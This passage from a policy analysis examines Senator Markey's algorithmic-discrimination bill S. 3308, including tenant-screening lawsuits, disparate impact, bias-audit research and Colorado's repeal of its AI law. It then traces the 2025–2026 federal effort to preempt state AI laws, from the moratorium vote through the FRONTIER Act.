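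By contrast, the company won a case brought against it under its former name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions. Carmen Arroyo wanted her disabled son to move in with her in Connecticut. Her landlord refused after CoreLogic's software reported a criminal record, which was a pending shoplifting charge that the authorities later withdrew. She sued in 2018. In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled that CoreLogic was not liable under the Fair Housing Act. The judges accepted that the act can apply to screening companies, but found that CoreLogic had not caused the denial because the landlord had chosen which records counted and made the decision.

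The cases involved different products, and Judge Kelley ruled before any evidence was presented, while the Connecticut case had gone through a ten-day trial. Even so, a screening company can apparently reduce its risk under current law by leaving the final decision to the landlord. SafeRent tried that defense in Massachusetts, according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*. S. 3308 would mostly eliminate that defense because it would cover anyone who sells an algorithm that contributes to a disparate impact.

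Federal housing law also does not prohibit discrimination against people for using vouchers. Louis could make that claim only because Massachusetts law does. On at least these two points, Markey's bill would go further than existing federal law.

### The case against

The bill has no exemption for small businesses. Someone who rents out one apartment and buys a screening score would be a deployer, and would have to write a preliminary evaluation, possibly hire an auditor, and complete an assessment every year. A landlord who pasted applications into a chatbot and asked for a summary would arguably be a deployer too. The chatbot's maker might then be a developer, and the bill would bar it from knowingly offering the model for any consequential action it had not evaluated. That rule would be difficult to follow for a product people can use for almost anything.

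Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, warned in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America* (2025) that state bills against algorithmic discrimination would burden ordinary businesses with risk plans and impact assessments for routine uses of AI. The Consumer Data Industry Association (2023), which represents credit bureaus and screening companies, backed SafeRent's attempt to have Louis's case dismissed. Neither was addressing S. 3308, but both objections apply to it. The bill's penalties strengthen these objections, because a company facing a penalty of 4 percent of its revenue for one mistake might settle a weak claim or stop using a tool that was fairer than the manager it replaced.

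The deepest disagreement is over disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact cases, arguing that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to balance their results. The doctrine does create a real difficulty when groups differ in credit history for reasons a landlord had no part in. An accurate prediction of missed rent may then produce unequal results, and the landlord would have to accept more risk or adjust the score with race in mind, which may itself be illegal.

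Markey's test allows for this up to a point, because a company could keep using an accurate score if it was necessary and no less harmful method would do. Counting Louis's voucher would probably make the score both fairer and more accurate, since guaranteed rent affects whether a tenant pays. The conflict is sharper over credit history, which may be a useful predictor and still exclude more Black applicants. Testing is needed to find out how often a company can shrink such a gap without losing much accuracy, and the results will vary by algorithm.

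Meanwhile, the administration has been removing disparate impact from federal rules. In December 2025, the Justice Department did so for programs that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In January 2026, the housing department proposed deleting its own disparate impact rules (HUD, 2026). Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported similar steps by those two departments in June and July.

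The housing change matters least because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate impact claims. Landlords must therefore keep checking their policies whatever HUD does, as the lawyer Harry Kelly advised in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026). The changes for federally funded programs matter more because private citizens have been unable to sue over disparate impact under the law covering those programs since 2001, so nobody else can enforce that protection if the agencies stop.

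In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general promised in guidance to keep enforcing civil rights protections, which NFHA (2026) welcomed. S. 3308 would write the doctrine into a statute that no agency could repeal and let individuals enforce it. This makes the bill more valuable to its supporters than it was in 2024, and gives Trump a stronger reason to veto it.

### Do audits find bias and reduce it?

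For *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave several language models résumés that differed in the applicant's apparent race or sex and asked whom to interview. In simple tests, an instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent. The models favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men, and S. 3308 would treat these disparities like any others.

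The researchers then altered the models' internal representations of race and sex, which brought the gap below 2.5 percent in every case and usually below 1 percent. Testing can therefore find bias, and developers can sometimes remove most of it. But an auditor who used the simple test would have passed a biased system. Under S. 3308, a developer's auditor would have to describe whether the test conditions were comparable to real use, but the bill does not specify what should happen if they were not.

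Getting companies to carry out audits can be difficult. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for applicants. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so the researchers could not tell how many of the rest were breaking it.

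New York's state comptroller examined enforcement of the city's law in December 2025. The city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. S. 3308 would improve on that law by requiring companies to file even when they find no plausible harm, but a company that decided its software was not a covered algorithm would file nothing.

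Appealing to a human may also help less than it seems. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among job candidates for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of each race at about equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one, but when the AI favored one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90 percent of the time. A reviewer who sees the algorithm's score first might also follow it, which is a reason for the FTC to prefer reviewers who have not seen it.

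### Colorado's retreat

Colorado came closest to trying Markey's approach. Its 2024 law would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to run risk-management programs and conduct impact assessments (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with misgivings, complaining that it would regulate the results of using AI regardless of intent. Trump makes much the same objection to disparate impact. The December 2025 order also singled out the law for criticism.

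The law never took effect. Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before the June 30 start date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described broad support from both parties. The new law drops the risk programs, the impact assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination. It keeps disclosure, a right to correct wrong personal data and, in some cases, a right to human review, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by EPIC, a privacy group that regrets the loss of the testing requirements.

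Colorado repealed the law before anyone had to comply, so there is no evidence from the state on whether impact assessments reduce bias or cost too much. The repeal does suggest that such requirements are hard to sustain politically, because Democrats controlled the state government and still gave up the law's central duty before testing it. S. 3308 would go further than the Colorado law by requiring independent audits and allowing individuals to sue.

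Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) is less pessimistic about the change. The law firm points out that the replacement covers more financial and health care companies and stops developers and deployers from using contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies that remain liable may still test their algorithms, but without mandatory assessments, it will be hard for outsiders to tell how many do.

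## Whether Washington should override state AI laws

Colorado's legislature chose to replace its AI law under outside pressure. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had both sued over the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The department's suit was part of a federal effort against state AI laws that had begun in Congress a year earlier. Markey was one of the effort's main opponents in the Senate.

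### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. One section would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology. Massachusetts, for example, could still have punished a landlord for refusing housing vouchers, whether or not the landlord used software to do it, but it could not have enforced a law written specifically for tenant-screening algorithms.

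To meet the Senate's budget test for reconciliation bills, Ted Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money. The two sides disagreed about how much money states could lose. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states regulating AI would lose access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. Cantwell warned that the commerce secretary could make states accept the deal or lose all their money from BEAD, the $42 billion federal program to extend broadband. Split equally among the 50 states, the fund would provide $10 million each and BEAD about $840 million each. A state might give up $10 million to keep its AI laws, but it would be unlikely to give up $840 million.

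Markey spoke against the House provision on June 3 and announced a week later that he would try to remove it. At the end of the month, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a compromise that would have lasted five years and exempted some laws, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice, and laws that protect children. But the exemption covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

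That condition could have undone the exemption. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, pointed to a comma that made the condition apply to the whole list of exempt laws. The burden of the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so the compromise probably would not have protected the law Blackburn most wanted to save. Markey called the compromise "a wolf in sheep's clothing". On June 30 he and Cantwell filed an amendment to remove the whole section. That night Blackburn abandoned the compromise and joined Cantwell in offering an amendment that also removed the section.

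The Senate adopted Blackburn's version, amendment 2814, by 99 votes to 1 on July 1. Accounts differ on who sponsored it. A draft prepared for the U.S. Senate names only Blackburn and Cantwell. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) adds Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, and Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) adds both Collins and Markey. The Congressional Record for June 30 shows Amy Klobuchar, Lisa Murkowski and Andy Kim joining as cosponsors at Blackburn's request. These additions would not include original cosponsors, so Markey's absence is consistent with his claim to be a cosponsor. He was probably an original cosponsor, but Blackburn led the amendment. His clearest contribution was the earlier amendment he filed with Cantwell.

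The 99–1 margin exaggerates how many senators oppose preemption. According to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025), Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. After the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the section. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider bill, voted to keep it. Still, opposition outside the Senate was broad. The Office of Senator Edward Markey's *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium* (2025) reported that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium.

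### The December 2025 order

By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to override state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House leaders, with Trump's support, hoped to put it in the annual defense bill but dropped the idea in early December for lack of votes. Trump signed the December 2025 order on the 11th.

A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump gave federal agencies ways to put pressure on the states:

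- The attorney general would form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would publish a list of state laws it considered onerous.
- States with such laws would lose BEAD money left over after the construction of broadband networks, and agencies would consider similar conditions on other grants.
- The FTC and the FCC would look for ways to displace state laws through federal policy.

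The task force still needs a legal ground for each suit. It could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce too heavily, but the Supreme Court made that harder in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on pork from pigs kept in tight pens, although farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. Free speech is probably a better ground against laws that dictate what a chatbot must disclose or may produce. The funding condition is weak for a different reason, which is that Congress decides how to spend federal money, and the Senate had rejected a similar condition five months earlier.

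Markey responded that December with the *States' Right to Regulate AI Act*, S. 3557. Its one operative sentence would bar the use of federal money to "implement, administer, or enforce" the order. Government lawyers are paid with federal money, so the bill would shut down the task force and stop the Commerce Department from drawing up its list.

But S. 3557 would not give states any new protection from preemption. The Justice Department could argue that it was suing a state under its ordinary powers rather than under the order, and companies could also sue. Trump could also issue a new order with a different title. The bill is short enough to fit into a spending bill, where Congress often puts such bans, though Trump could still veto it.

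### Lawsuits and agency action in 2026

Colorado rewrote its law before any court ruled on the two suits, so the task force got a political result but no legal precedent. In August the Justice Department backed another xAI suit, this one against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" software, which makes fake nude images of real people (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)).

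The Minnesota case supports Markey's warning that an exemption may protect less than it seems to. The December 2025 order said the White House's proposed legislation should spare child safety laws. That exemption applied only to what Trump would ask Congress to pass and did not limit what the Justice Department could challenge in court.

The FTC voted 2–0 on July 1 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and courts are free to disagree. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had repealed its law about seven weeks before the vote. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed it as an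 open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law.

### From a ban to a bargain

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". That June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which offered more in return for overriding state laws. It would have restricted state AI laws for three years and required companies that build frontier models, the most advanced ones, to disclose more about them and report serious safety incidents. The draft also covered independent verification and whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

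The draft divided people who were willing to accept some preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that its sweeping preemption would do more harm than its safety rules would do good. He wanted Congress to fix the bill rather than drop it. This is probably the strongest middle position, because he weighs the protections a federal law would add against those it would remove, and the 2025 moratorium would have added none.

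On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors and enforce laws that are not specific to AI. The federal government would gain emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). States might argue that the word "new" spares laws they have already passed.

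On November 19 Trahan published a summary that went further, calling for "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal law would stay in force. The table shows how each proposal would probably affect three kinds of state law.

| Proposal | Ban on biased tenant-screening algorithms | Child safety rules for chatbots | Safety reports from frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
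| House moratorium, May 2025 | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years | Blocked for ten years |
| Cruz's version, June 2025 | State could lose federal money | State could lose federal money | State could lose federal money |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | State could lose federal money | Exempt unless the burden on AI is "undue or disproportionate" | State could lose federal money |
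| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Survives | Survives | New duties blocked |
| FRONTIER Act with a floor, November 2026 | Survives | Survives | Survives if more protective than federal law |

The FRONTIER Act would therefore leave in place most state laws that resemble Markey's own bills. The main uncertainty is whether it would override a state civil rights law that puts duties on the company that builds an algorithm, because a court could read "developer" broadly.

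The Senate made less progress. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. By the end of November, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws, and the FRONTIER Act had not left committee. Once Democrats control both chambers in January, supporters of preemption will need Democratic votes, while Democrats will still have to get past Trump's veto. Deadlock would block most of Markey's bills, but it helps him in this dispute because state laws stay in force if Congress does nothing.

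The need for Trump's signature also gives opponents of heavy regulation some leverage. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argued that the new Congress had a chance to pass light federal rules that address the main concerns without slowing innovation. Supporters of a broader override can also try again to pass it through the defense bill.

### The case for one national rule

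The best argument for a national rule is that without one, AI developers may in practice have to follow the strictest state's law everywhere, because they offer the same model across the country and making a separate version for each state would be expensive. Legislators in California would then be setting rules for people in Texas, who cannot vote them out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Cruz in May 2025 that it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation". Supporters of preemption add that small companies have fewer lawyers to follow all those rules, and that time spent on compliance helps Chinese competitors.

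This argument is weaker for deployers. A landlord with one building in Boston has to follow Massachusetts law but not Colorado's. A national employer has to follow many states' rules, but it already does so for wages and sick leave. The FRONTIER Act would limit state rules for developers but not for deployers, so it would do little for a small business that faces different state rules on hiring software. It would most help frontier developers, which can best afford lawyers.

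How much state laws help China depends on what they require. Publishing a safety report costs a frontier developer little compared with training the model, but a state power to block a release could delay it by months. Chinese companies that sell to Americans have to obey the same state laws, and at home they have had to register many public chatbots with the government since 2023. The China argument is therefore a good reason to object to some state laws, but a poor one for suspending all of them for ten years.

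### Markey's case for the states

Markey argues that states have been protecting people while Congress has done little, so removing state laws would leave people with almost no protection. Blackburn, who disagrees with him about most things, made the same point before the vote. She said Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes, and added, "But you know who has passed it? It is our states."

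A company that faces several state laws may also support a federal law to replace them, but it has less reason to do so if Congress suspends the state laws first. The change from the 2025 moratorium, which offered no federal protections, to the FRONTIER Act fits this argument. But state pressure was not the only cause. Bullock traced a shift in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking abilities.

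Another advantage of state laws is that a mistake affects fewer people than a federal one would, and other states can learn from it. Colorado corrected what its leaders saw as a bad law before it took effect. Opponents of state AI laws can reply that companies spent two years preparing for rules that never applied, which is a drawback of letting states experiment.

### How much do differing laws cost?

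When the Senate voted in 2025, there were nearly 100 state AI laws and almost 1,000 bills, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Those counts are a poor measure of compliance costs because most state bills fail, and many that pass cover narrow subjects, such as fake videos of candidates or a state agency's own use of AI. A software company might have to follow only a few of these laws.

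In a better-known estimate, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, projected in 2022 that fifty different state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. But only about 20 states have passed comprehensive privacy laws, and most borrowed heavily from Virginia's. Complying with a second similar law costs much less than complying with the first.

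States have started to copy each other on frontier AI too. California passed a safety transparency law in September 2025. New York's governor signed a similar bill that December, after getting legislators to agree to bring it closer to California's. If other states also follow California, developers will face something close to a national standard without an act of Congress, but if they write conflicting rules, Altman's complaint will become much more persuasive.

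Preemption would also save companies only the extra compliance cost caused by differences between state laws, which is probably much smaller than the totals that opponents of state regulation cite. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* pointed out that companies would still have to keep inventories of their AI systems, collect documents from vendors and review risks.

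### Have states held back?

The threat of lawsuits and lost funding has not stopped states from acting. Illinois passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that in October, eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe when it was not.

Colorado is the main example on the other side, but its retreat began before the December 2025 order. Legislators had postponed the law in August 2025, and the governor had doubted it from the start. The federal suit may have affected the final version, but it is hard to credit the order with the whole repeal. Public actions also don't show how many legislators dropped a bill because they feared losing broadband money.

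Supporters of preemption can also cite the OpenAI suits, because the attorneys general relied on general consumer protection laws, which the FRONTIER Act would preserve. If those laws are enough to punish a company for a dangerous chatbot, states have less need for special AI laws. But, as with biased algorithms, such suits usually come after the harm is done.

Many state officials also want federal rules. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive framework, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). Their request does not commit them to giving up their states' own protections.

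### A minimum or a maximum?

A federal minimum protects people in states that have done nothing, and lets other states respond to new problems without waiting for Congress. But companies would still face different rules in different states, which is the complaint that started the dispute. A federal maximum would solve that problem, but if Congress set the standard too low, no state could require more.

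Markey's draft data center bill would set a federal minimum standard, and Trahan's proposal would do much the same for frontier AI safety. Trahan's proposal would give Markey's side most of what it wants, so the companies that asked for one national rule may lose interest in it.

A floor also requires someone to decide which law is more protective. Suppose federal law requires an audit every two years with published results, while a state requires an annual audit that the company can keep secret. A court would have to decide whether frequency or openness protects people better. Federal medical privacy law has used a similar test for more than 20 years. Hospitals have learned to work with it, though they still need lawyers to compare the rules state by state.

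The three-year limit in the June draft was another possible compromise. It would have given companies three years of uniform rules, then returned power to the states unless Congress renewed the override. But three years is a long time in AI, and companies would probably lobby for an extension before it ended.

Markey's children's privacy law, COPPA, shows how much can depend on a federal law's wording. Parents sued Google under state law over the tracking of children on YouTube, and Google argued that COPPA's ban on "inconsistent" state liability blocked the suit. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2022, holding that states may punish the same conduct that COPPA forbids because such laws are consistent with it.
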